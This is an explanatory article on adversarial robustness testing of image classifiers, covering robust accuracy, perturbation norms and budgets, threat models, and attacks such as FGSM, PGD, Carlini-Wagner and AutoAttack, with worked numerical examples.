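# Testing AI models with small input perturbations, and what the tests establish

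## What a small-perturbation test measures

A small-perturbation test checks whether a machine-learning model still gives the right answer when its input changes slightly. A tester takes an input with a known correct answer, such as a photograph of a dog, and makes a change, called a perturbation, so small that a person would still call it a dog. If the model now returns "cat", it has failed on that photograph. Some testers draw perturbations at random, but most of the research concerns a harder test, in which an algorithm searches for the most damaging perturbation the rules allow. Researchers call such an algorithm an attack, even when nobody has hostile aims.

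### Score, loss and gradient

The simplest models to test this way are classifiers. A classifier takes a list of numbers as input and returns one label from a fixed set. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the list has 3,072 entries, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The model computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. With only two labels, a single score is enough, and the model returns one label above a threshold and the other below it. The label changes abruptly at the threshold, but the score usually changes smoothly. A search for a perturbation that changes the label can therefore use the score to check whether a small change has brought it closer to the threshold, even if the label is still the same.

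The loss measures how wrong the model's output is, given the correct label. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each input value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Developers train a model by using the gradient with respect to its internal weights to adjust those weights and reduce the loss. Many attacks keep the weights fixed and adjust the input to increase the loss.

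### The discovery of 2013

Early work on evading classifiers dealt largely with spam filters and linear models, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) extended this work to any classifier whose score has a gradient. Its algorithm starts from an input that the classifier labels correctly, moves it in small steps in the direction that lowers the score fastest, and pulls it back whenever it goes beyond a set distance from the original.

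They first showed the method on handwritten digits. A linear classifier had learned to separate 3s from 7s, and the search altered a correctly classified "3" until the classifier labelled it "7". The search could change the image by at most 5,000 grey levels in total across 784 pixels, an average of about 6 out of 255 per pixel. The altered image looked only faintly like a 7. They then tested a more realistic case, a detector of malicious PDF files that counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but risks corrupting the file by removing them, so the search could only add them. Five to ten additions almost always got a malicious file past the linear detector. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a review of attacks on PDF detectors, credits these experiments with first showing that non-linear malware detectors also fail in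 this way.

In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the weakness in deep neural networks for image recognition in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and named the altered inputs "adversarial examples". They found one for every sample they tried. On some photograph collections, a person could not tell the altered images from the originals, and one altered image often fooled several networks with different designs or training data. Random noise did far less harm than deliberate changes. A model can therefore do well on noisy images and still fail on images that a search for errors has altered less.

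An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the model gives a wrong output. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to running these tests, that in many papers the term applies only if the model also classified the original correctly, while in some it covers any altered input that the model labels differently from the original.

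### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Two percentages summarise most tests. Suppose the test set holds N inputs x₁ to x_N with correct labels y₁ to y_N, and write f(x) for the label that the model returns on input x. Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged inputs that the model gets right:

clean accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ ]

The bracket counts 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 when it is false. Robust accuracy replaces that statement with a much more demanding one:

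robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here δ is the perturbation, ‖δ‖ is its size under a chosen norm (a rule for measuring size), and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size the test allows. In a common test on small images, the size of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value, and ε is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary digital image. Testers pick budgets small enough that the correct label should stay the same, since otherwise a changed answer would not be an error. The second formula also covers the unchanged input (δ = 0), so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

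Clean accuracy and robust accuracy can differ widely even for the best models of their time. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public ranking of image classifiers by robust accuracy. In a snapshot whose newest entries date from March 2021, the leading model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour images, had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a measured robust accuracy of 66.56%. Out of every 100 images, it misclassified about 8 without perturbations and about 26 more with them.

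Robust accuracy thus counts both ordinary mistakes and mistakes caused by the perturbation, so a model with low robust accuracy may just be a poor classifier. For this reason, *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of attacks that work without access to a model's internals, instead reports the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that the attack makes the model misclassify. If clean accuracy is 100%, this rate equals one minus the robust accuracy. The attacks succeeded on about 28% of the images that the CIFAR-10 leader had classified correctly.

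### Why a failed attack proves little

The requirement "for every δ" is hard to check. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, usually stored in 8 bits each. If each value can move by up to eight steps either way, there can be as many as 17 to the power 3,072 allowed versions, a number with about 3,780 digits. Nobody can run the model on all of them. Croce and colleagues point out that computing exact robust accuracy under the usual norms is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

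So testers run an attack. For each input xᵢ the attack returns one perturbation aᵢ within the budget, the worst it could find, and the tester computes

measured robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ + aᵢ) = yᵢ ]

If the model classifies an input correctly under every allowed perturbation, it also does so under aᵢ, so the input counts in this sum as well. But the model may classify an input correctly under aᵢ and misclassify it under another perturbation that the attack never tried. Errors in the search can therefore only raise measured robust accuracy, which makes it an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

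A successful attack proves that the model is not robust at that input, because anyone with the model can run the altered input and see the wrong label. If an attack fails, a different attack, or the same one with other settings, might still succeed. Carlini and colleagues call robustness "a negative goal", since it requires that no attack works. Failed attacks can support a claim of robustness but cannot prove it.

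The 2013 malware experiments already contained an example. With the plain version of the search, neural networks looked much harder to evade than the other detectors. Biggio and colleagues traced this to the networks' score, which was almost flat far from the threshold. The gradient there was close to zero, so for most malicious files the search stopped after a few steps. They then added a term to the objective that drew each file towards the features of known harmless files. This gave the search a direction even where the score was flat. It then evaded the same networks far more often, which lowered the estimate of their robustness.

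How loose the bound can be depends on the model and the attack. For the CIFAR-10 leader, a standard set of four attacks gave a bound of 66.58%, and adding a fifth attack lowered it to 66.56%, a difference of two images in 10,000. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), by contrast, describes a classifier of handwritten digits for which two attacks produced bounds more than 22 percentage points apart. A tester who had run only the weaker attack could not have detected the problem from the score. Close agreement between attacks does not prove that the bound is tight either, since similar attacks may miss the same failures.

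More test data does not correct for perturbations that an attack misses. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, contrast the average loss on a held-out test set with the loss under a particular attack. The first is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new data from the same source. It may be too high or too low, but the error shrinks as the test set grows. The second is biased, always making the model look safer than it is. With 10,000 images and a measured robust accuracy near 66%, the standard error from the choice of images is about half a percentage point, which does not include the error from perturbations the attack missed. Establishing a lower bound on robust accuracy requires a different method, a mathematical proof that no allowed perturbation changes the label.

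### Why small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses only a linear model to explain how changes too small to notice can overturn a confident classification. The model gives an input x the score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, one per input value, and a positive score means the correct label. Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the score by w·δ, the sum of each weight times the change to its input value.

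Suppose there are 3,072 input values on a scale from 0 to 1, every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and no value may change by more than 8/255, or about 0.0314. The most harmful perturbation lowers every value with a positive weight and raises every value with a negative one, each by the full amount. Every value then takes 0.0314 × 0.01, or about 0.000314, off the score, and all the contributions point the same way:

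3,072 × 0.000314 ≈ 0.96

Now change every value by the same amount but toss a coin for each direction. The contributions are as large as before, but about half of them push the score up. On average they cancel, and what remains has a standard deviation of

√3,072 × 0.000314 ≈ 0.017

The harmful perturbation changes the score about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) as much as a typical random one. It lowers an image's score from 0.5 to about −0.46, so the image receives the wrong label. For a perturbation chosen by coin tosses to do the same, its effect on the score would have to be 29 standard deviations from the average, which will not happen in any feasible number of trials.

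The ratio grows with the size of the input, because the directed shift is proportional to the number of values and the random shift only to its square root. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, which has 150,528 values, the ratio would be about 388. Goodfellow and colleagues add that an 8-bit image discards all differences below 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not respond to changes that small, although a weighted sum over enough inputs does.

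They tested the directed change on a real linear model, a logistic regression that separated handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The error rate rose to 99% when each pixel could move by up to 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, a larger budget than the 8/255 above. For a two-label linear model, pushing every value against its weight gives exactly the worst perturbation, so the measured robust accuracy of 1% is the true figure for those images.

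Deep networks offer no such guarantee, but random noise was a poor substitute for a directed search there too. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise added to each pixel, hoping this would help. Depending on the type of noise, the networks misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Linearity is a less certain explanation for the weakness of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many separate linear pieces of the network, which contradicts the explanation's central assumption.

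Safety engineers have reason to prefer a directed search because random trials are bad at exposing rare faults. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion trials. The test appeals to regulators because a stated budget, a stated set of inputs and a reported percentage together form a claim that an outsider can try to refute.

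## Choosing the perturbations, their size and the attacker

A robust accuracy score means little without the rules of the test. Security researchers write these rules down as a threat model, which states assumptions about the attacker's goal, the changes the attacker can make and what the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues call for one even in tests unrelated to security. Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute, since a tester who may change a photograph without limit can replace it with a different one. Scores from different threat models should not be ranked together. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, warns that an attack that must produce one particular action measures a different risk from an attack that only has to spoil the task.

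### What must stay stable, and under which changes

A common definition calls a model robust if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. Testers cannot apply this definition directly because it does not specify which output matters or what "small" means. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) therefore ask two questions about any system: robustness of what, and robustness to what?

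"Robustness of what" concerns the part of the system's performance that has to hold up, and how much of it the user can afford to lose. If M is the chosen metric and τ the largest acceptable loss, the requirement is

M(unchanged inputs) − M(perturbed inputs) ≤ τ

The metric should reflect which errors do harm. A filter that selects videos for children needs high precision, meaning that nearly all the videos it lets through are harmless, even if it blocks some harmless ones. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may care more about recall, the share of actual shoplifters that the system flags, and accept false alarms. Overall accuracy would be a poor choice for the video filter, because it could stay the same if a perturbation made the filter let through more harmful videos but wrongly block fewer harmless ones. The acceptable loss also depends on the use, and Tamponi and colleagues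 set it lower where the risks are higher, as in clinical decisions.

Which perturbations to test depends on the model's use and the type of data. Deliberate manipulation matters for a self-driving car but perhaps not for an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. Software that reads CT scans may have to work across different scanner models, patient sizes and radiation doses. Noise and blur affect images, while typing errors and swapped words affect text.

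Most research on image classifiers permits all changes below a certain size and requires the label to stay the same. This is practical because, if no permitted change affects the correct label, testers can reuse the original image's label without anyone looking at the altered image. Whether that condition holds depends on how the tester measures size.

### Four norms

Four norms are in use. For a perturbation δ that changes the i-th input value by δᵢ, they are

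L0: ‖δ‖₀ = the number of values with δᵢ ≠ 0

L1: ‖δ‖₁ = Σᵢ |δᵢ|

L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √( Σᵢ δᵢ² )

L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|

L0 counts the changed values and ignores how far each one moves. L1 adds up the changes, L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, and L-infinity is the largest single change. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), an overview of the subject, uses the usual term "norm ball" for the set of all perturbations within a given budget. Two perturbations of a 3,072-value CIFAR-10 image, on a scale from 0 to 1, show how differently the norms rank the same changes:

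| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One value moves by 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The common budgets for these images are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 just fits the L-infinity budget but has an L2 length of √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. A change spread evenly over the image could move each value by only 2.3 levels out of 255 within the L2 budget. Moving one value by 0.4 fits the L2 budget but is almost 13 times the L-infinity budget. Neither set of permitted changes contains the other, so passing one test does not imply passing the other.

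A fair test of a published claim therefore has to use the norm in the claim. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to be robust to perturbations up to an L2 length of 1.5. An adversarial example with an L-infinity perturbation below 0.1 is a useful finding about that model, but it refutes the claim only if the perturbation's L2 length is also below 1.5. On a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation within that L-infinity limit can have an L2 length of as much as 5.5.

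Even within one norm, changes that use the same budget can look very different. An L1 budget of 4 lets an attack turn four values from fully off to fully on, or change all 3,072 values in the image by a third of a grey level each. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the L1 budget and added a limit on the change to any single value. They tried three attacks on six ordinary image classifiers and looked for the tightest limit at which each attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate. In all 18 cases that limit was 32/255 or lower, and the median attack kept 97% of its original success rate. The large, conspicuous changes typical of L1 attacks were therefore mostly unnecessary on these models. Results varied more on models trained to resist attacks.

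### Where the customary budgets come from

Goodfellow and colleagues chose the L-infinity norm because 8-bit images round pixel values. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this "a reasonable but arbitrary choice", since people also notice how many pixels have changed. Rounding justifies a norm and, at most, a budget of one grey level, but not a budget of eight grey levels.

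Goodfellow (2018) later offered a better argument in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, using MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits (28 by 28 grey pixels). He compared digits of different classes and found, for example, a 7 and a 9 only 3.21 apart in L2. Changing every pixel by 0.3 leaves a digit easy to read but has an L2 length of 8.4, so the 7 is closer in L2 to the 9 than to a readable copy of itself. L-infinity, the largest change to any one pixel, gives the correct ranking, with 0.996 for the 9 and 0.3 for the copy. Goodfellow adds that other examples can favour L0 or L1.

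Researchers mostly reuse perturbation budgets from earlier work. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used L-infinity budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8 levels out of 255 for CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues adopted the established budgets for their public ranking, including 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. *SORA* (2026), on a faster way to train robust models, still justifies 8/255 as "similar to all previous works", although *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) used 4/255 and an L2 budget of 0.314 on CIFAR-10.

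*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) explains how it set such budgets without tuning them. It takes 0.5 as the "relatively standard" L2 budget for CIFAR-10 and scales it up for larger images, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of values in the image. A 224 by 224 photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so its budget is seven times as large, or 3.5.

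Such budgets correspond only weakly to human perception. They can exclude changes that people barely notice and allow changes that badly degrade an image. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it is a large change in every one of these norms. They also reproduce a set of pictures at the same L2 distance from one photograph, some hard to tell from it and others badly degraded. A larger budget allows more harmless changes, but also more harmful ones.

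### Permitted changes that alter the right answer

If a permitted change turns a 3 into a 5, a model that still answers "3" is wrong, but the test counts it as right. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied this error in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. It is called excessive invariance, and it occurs when the correct label changes but the model's answer does not. Ordinary small-perturbation tests check only for excessive sensitivity, where the model's answer changes although the correct label has not.

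To produce the opposite error, they took MNIST digits and altered each one using the nearest digit of another class as a guide, allowing small shifts and rotations in the search. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label. At the usual L-infinity budget of 0.3, 21% of the automated alterations and 26% of the handmade ones succeeded. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. A budget of 0.4 lets white strokes fade to 0.6 and the black background rise to 0.4, which leaves little of the old digit's contrast.

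They then examined a model with a certificate, a mathematical proof of robustness within the budget. The proof covered 87% of the test images at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automated alterations at that size, the model returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human raters on only 63%. On the 50 handmade alterations, it agreed with the raters on 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model keeps the original label, which was no longer true for many of these images.

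Training for robustness made this error more common. When automated alterations within a budget of 0.4 changed the label people gave an image, an undefended model agreed with the new label 51% of the time, while a model with a measured robust accuracy of 60% at that budget agreed only 8% of the time. These percentages come from just 37 images, but every robust model in the comparison did worse than the undefended one.

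Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that solves this problem is as hard as the classification task itself. If a measure always placed images with the same correct label closer together than images with different labels, a program with one labelled example of each class could classify any new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest example.

Perturbations that mislead people are easier to find on MNIST, because its customary budget is almost ten times that for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) as evidence that changes of 25/255, about three times the usual budget, can reliably mislead people. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports the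 same problem at the usual budget of 8/255. The team's best model had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so it misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to label those images. The team judged an image valid if two of the four, or one confident human, gave the original label, and 727 images failed. For 39% of the 727, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the model. Without the 727 images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%.

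Three raters from the research team are a weak basis for a general figure, and the images came from an attack on one unusually robust model. That model's robustness may explain part of the result. An attack can fool a weak model with meaningless noise, but to fool a strong one it may have to make the image really resemble another class. If so, the same budget becomes more likely to change an image's true class as models improve. *SORA* already lowers its budget to 3/255 for a set of greyscale medical images, partly to avoid changing their true labels.

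### What the attacker knows

In a white-box test the attacker has the complete model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. In a black-box test the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, which may be full probabilities or just a label. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says a threat model between these extremes should specify whether the attacker knows the architecture, weights, training algorithm, training data and any random numbers the model draws, and whether an attacker without the weights may query the model. It recommends giving the attacker at least knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm, and query access.

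That recommendation follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system must stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. Carlini and colleagues let a defender keep something secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it through queries. New random numbers drawn for each input can qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A model that is robust to every white-box attacker is also robust to black-box attackers, but the reverse does not hold.

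A black-box test also needs to state a limit on the number of queries, which should be one that the operator of the real system could enforce. A slower attack is not evidence that a model is more robust. *Obfuscated Gradients* counts two models as equally robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds on one and one second on the other.

The order in which the developer and attacker act also matters. If attackers had to commit to a method first, the developer could collect their inputs and train on them. Gilmer and colleagues note that most research assumes the case that is harder for the developer, in which the attacker responds to the finished model.

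### What counts as a failure

The usual criterion accepts any wrong label. A stricter one requires a particular wrong label t, which the attacker has picked in advance. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines the two criteria in terms equivalent to

untargeted: f(x + δ) ≠ y

targeted: f(x + δ) = t, where t ≠ y

Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, so a model will look at least as robust under the targeted criterion. For some systems, only one kind of error matters much. The developer of a malware detector, for example, may care far more about malicious files classified as harmless than about the reverse.

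A tester can also drop the fixed budget and ask how large a perturbation has to be before the model fails:

mean distance to failure = (1/N) · Σᵢ min{ ‖δ‖ : f(xᵢ + δ) ≠ yᵢ }

This avoids an arbitrary threshold, but an average can hide a group of inputs on which the model fails after tiny changes. The measured distance is also too large whenever the attack misses the smallest successful perturbation.

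### Attackers who need not be subtle

Gilmer and colleagues object that these rules describe hardly any real attacker. They sorted attackers by what they can submit and looked for a realistic case of each kind:

| What the attacker can submit | Realistic case |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
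| Any input that would not arouse suspicion | A disguise that gets a banned person past a face-recognition camera and human guards |
| Any input that carries a required content | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Anything at all | An attempt to unlock a stolen phone |

Viewers of the boxing match do not mind if the video is obviously cropped, and a spammer writes a message from scratch, so neither attacker is limited to small changes. The research literature's favourite example, a stop sign subtly altered to confuse self-driving cars, is also a weak case for studying small perturbations, since an attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over. An attacker can also simply submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, and many defences against small perturbations make this easier because they lower accuracy on unmodified inputs.

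They illustrated the gap with the strongest MNIST defence of the time, which nobody had yet broken within its L-infinity budget of 0.3. Changing only background pixels, by any amount, left every digit readable and reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also caused mistakes, the first after a median of six queries.

Goodfellow, one of the paper's own authors, dissented in part. In his view, errors that an attacker can find easily and repeat at will deserve more weight than their share of all possible inputs suggests, and developers should weigh them by how often they expect an attacker. Suppose a defence costs c percentage points of clean accuracy, gains r points of robust accuracy, and faces an attacker on a share p of inputs. It pays off if p·r > (1 − p)·c, that is, if

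p > c / (c + r)

For one published defence the break-even point was 7.1%. Below that share of attacked inputs, the undefended model would make fewer mistakes.

Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, concede that resistance to small perturbations does not imply resistance to realistic attacks. They defend the test as a minimum because a model that fails under small changes will "almost certainly" fail under realistic ones too. Croce and colleagues likewise call this kind of robustness necessary but not sufficient. The argument holds when a real attacker can make every change the test allows, as someone who uploads an image file can. That attacker can cause every failure found in the test, so robust accuracy against them cannot be higher than in the test. The argument is weaker when the attacker cannot set individual input values, for instance when putting a sticker on a road sign, or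 has to keep a modified program working. The test is also a valid minimum only if the allowed perturbations leave the correct label unchanged. If a perturbation turns a 3 into a 5, a model has to keep answering 3 to pass, so a reliable model should fail.

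## How attacks search for a failure

Attacks treat the search for a failure as an optimisation problem. A fixed-budget attack looks for the perturbation within a set size limit that raises the loss most, while a minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's predicted label.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues turned their linear explanation of adversarial examples into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient once and moves every input value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

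x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ L(x, y) )

Here ∇ₓ L(x, y) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the sign function replaces each entry with +1, −1 or 0 according to its sign. The program then clips any value outside the valid range, such as a pixel darker than black. To push the model towards a particular wrong label t, the attack lowers the loss for t instead, with x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, t)).

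Suppose a model has two inputs, a and b, and computes the score 2a − b − 0.4, where a positive score gives the correct label. At (0.5, 0.4) the score is 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the model is right. Lowering the score raises the loss, and the score falls when a falls or b rises. With a budget of 0.1 per input, FGSM therefore moves to (0.4, 0.5), where the score is 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.1, and the model is wrong. The score depends twice as strongly on a as on b, but both inputs move by the full 0.1 because an L-infinity budget limits each input separately.

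A linear score has the same slope everywhere, but in a deep network the gradient gives the slope only at the starting point, and the slope may be quite different a short distance away. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites an experiment in which FGSM produced error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet with budgets from 2 to 32 grey levels. The largest budget allows every perturbation that the smallest one does and many more, but FGSM's single step made little use of the additional ones.

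### Many steps: projected gradient descent

A curved decision boundary can make the single step fail even when the gradient at the start is correct. If we add the term 20(b − 0.4)² to the example's score, the term and its slope are both zero at (0.5, 0.4), so FGSM computes the same gradient as before and again moves to (0.4, 0.5). The new term adds 0.2 there, making the score 0.1, so the attack fails. Raising b lowers the score only until b reaches 0.425, and the full step goes well past that point.

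Steps of 0.02, with a new gradient each time, find a failure that the single step missed:

| Step | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.148 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.112 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.068 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.42 | −0.012 |

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats such steps and keeps the result within the rules:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y) ) )

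The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which replaces an input outside the allowed set with the nearest one inside it. For an L-infinity budget, the projection clips each value to within ε of the original and to the valid range. A sixth step in the example would lower a to 0.38, and the projection would raise it back to 0.40. The attack returns the perturbation that produced the highest loss, which may not be the last one.

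The projection has to happen during the search. When Shirian and colleagues added a limit on each pixel value to L1 attacks, projecting after every step preserved up to 88 percentage points more attack success than clipping the finished perturbation. Clipping at the end removes part of the change after the search is over, when it can no longer be shifted to other pixels.

PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, whereas an older version, the basic iterative method, starts from the original image. Testers often repeat the search from several random points and count the input as a failure if any run succeeds. These restarts guard against local maxima, points where every small step lowers the loss although a higher loss exists elsewhere. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which made PGD the standard attack, argued that local maxima do little harm.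 Its runs from many random points ended at similar local maxima, and it concluded that no attack using only gradients would be stronger, as *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) recounts. However, runs that share a loss function and a step size can all miss the same failure, and later gradient-only attacks find more failures.

### The smallest perturbation: Carlini and Wagner

PGD tests one budget at a time. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), searched for the smallest perturbation that makes a model fail. Their attack replaces the requirement of a wrong label with a penalty based on the model's scores and minimises

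‖δ‖₂² + c · max( z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ , 0 )

Here zᵢ is the model's raw score, or logit, for label i, before conversion to a probability. The penalty is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels, and it reaches zero when the two scores are equal. The constant c weights the penalty against the size of the perturbation. If c is too small, the search stays near the original input and the model still gives the correct label, while too large a value may produce a larger perturbation than necessary. The attack therefore repeats the minimisation with different values of c and keeps the smallest perturbation that works.

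In the linear version of the example, the lead is the score 2a − b − 0.4. With c = 0.04, the best compromise lowers a by 0.04 and raises b by 0.02, which leaves a score of 0.1 and the correct label. With c = 0.08, the changes double and the score reaches exactly 0, the threshold. That perturbation has an L2 length of 0.089, compared with 0.141 for the FGSM step. It changes a twice as much as b because, for a given L2 length, the score falls most when each input changes in proportion to its effect on the score.

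The result lies almost on the decision boundary, so a tiny further change could restore the correct label. Testers who want an error that is harder to undo replace the 0 in the formula with a negative number −κ, and the search then continues until the rival label's score is ahead by κ. The attack is slow, as most implementations default to 10,000 steps in each of several runs.

### AutoAttack

With PGD, the tester must choose a step size, a number of steps and a loss function, and a poor choice can make a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020) set out to remove these choices in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their suite, AutoAttack, is the "standard set of four attacks" used to obtain the 66.58% bound for the top-ranked CIFAR-10 model.

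Its core is Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. The first steps have size 2ε, enough to cross the whole allowed range of a value. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the best loss has not improved since that check and the previous check left the step size unchanged. After each halving, it resumes from the best point so far. The long first interval lets the search cover a wide area, and the later, shorter ones refine what it has found. In the curved example, b keeps jumping between 0.42 and 0.44, on either side of the best value, 0.425, and only smaller steps would bring it closer. APGD also uses momentum, so each move includes a quarter of the previous one.

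Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models. With the usual loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, but the average gain was modest. Average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best single version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD. APGD with a different loss function lowered it to 48.53%.

The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. Croce and Hein compare it with the margin from Carlini and Wagner's attack and with a loss of their own, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

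cross-entropy: −ln p_y = −z_y + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

margin: −z_y + max_{i≠y} zᵢ

DLR: −( z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

In the DLR formula, z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Suppose a model gives the correct label a score of 5 and two others 3 and 1. The probability of the correct label is 0.87 and the cross-entropy loss is 0.14, so PGD has a gradient to follow. If all scores are multiplied by 100, every input keeps its label, so the model is exactly as robust as before. But the runner-up's probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient then becomes zero too, and PGD has no direction to follow. The DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 in both cases, because the factor of 100 cancels.

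AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with two older attacks:

| Attack | Method | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Raises the loss and accepts any wrong label | 1 run of 100 steps |
| APGD with targeted DLR | Aims at the nine highest-scoring wrong labels in turn | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| FAB (fast adaptive boundary) | Approximates the boundary with each of nine labels by a flat surface and looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses it | 9 runs of 100 steps |
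| Square Attack | Tries random changes and uses no gradients | 5,000 queries |

CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so nine targets cover every possible mistake on an image. Aiming at each target separately takes more computation than one untargeted run but finds more failures. It gave a lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 labels) and ImageNet, by up to 12.5 percentage points.

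AutoAttack counts an image as a failure if any of its four attacks succeeds. Using different attacks matters because each can miss failures that another finds. On one CIFAR-10 model, APGD with cross-entropy gave a robust accuracy of 89.48%, while targeted APGD and FAB both gave 0%. On another, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. Targeted APGD was the most reliable of the four, with a robust accuracy always within 12 points of the best attack's on the same model.

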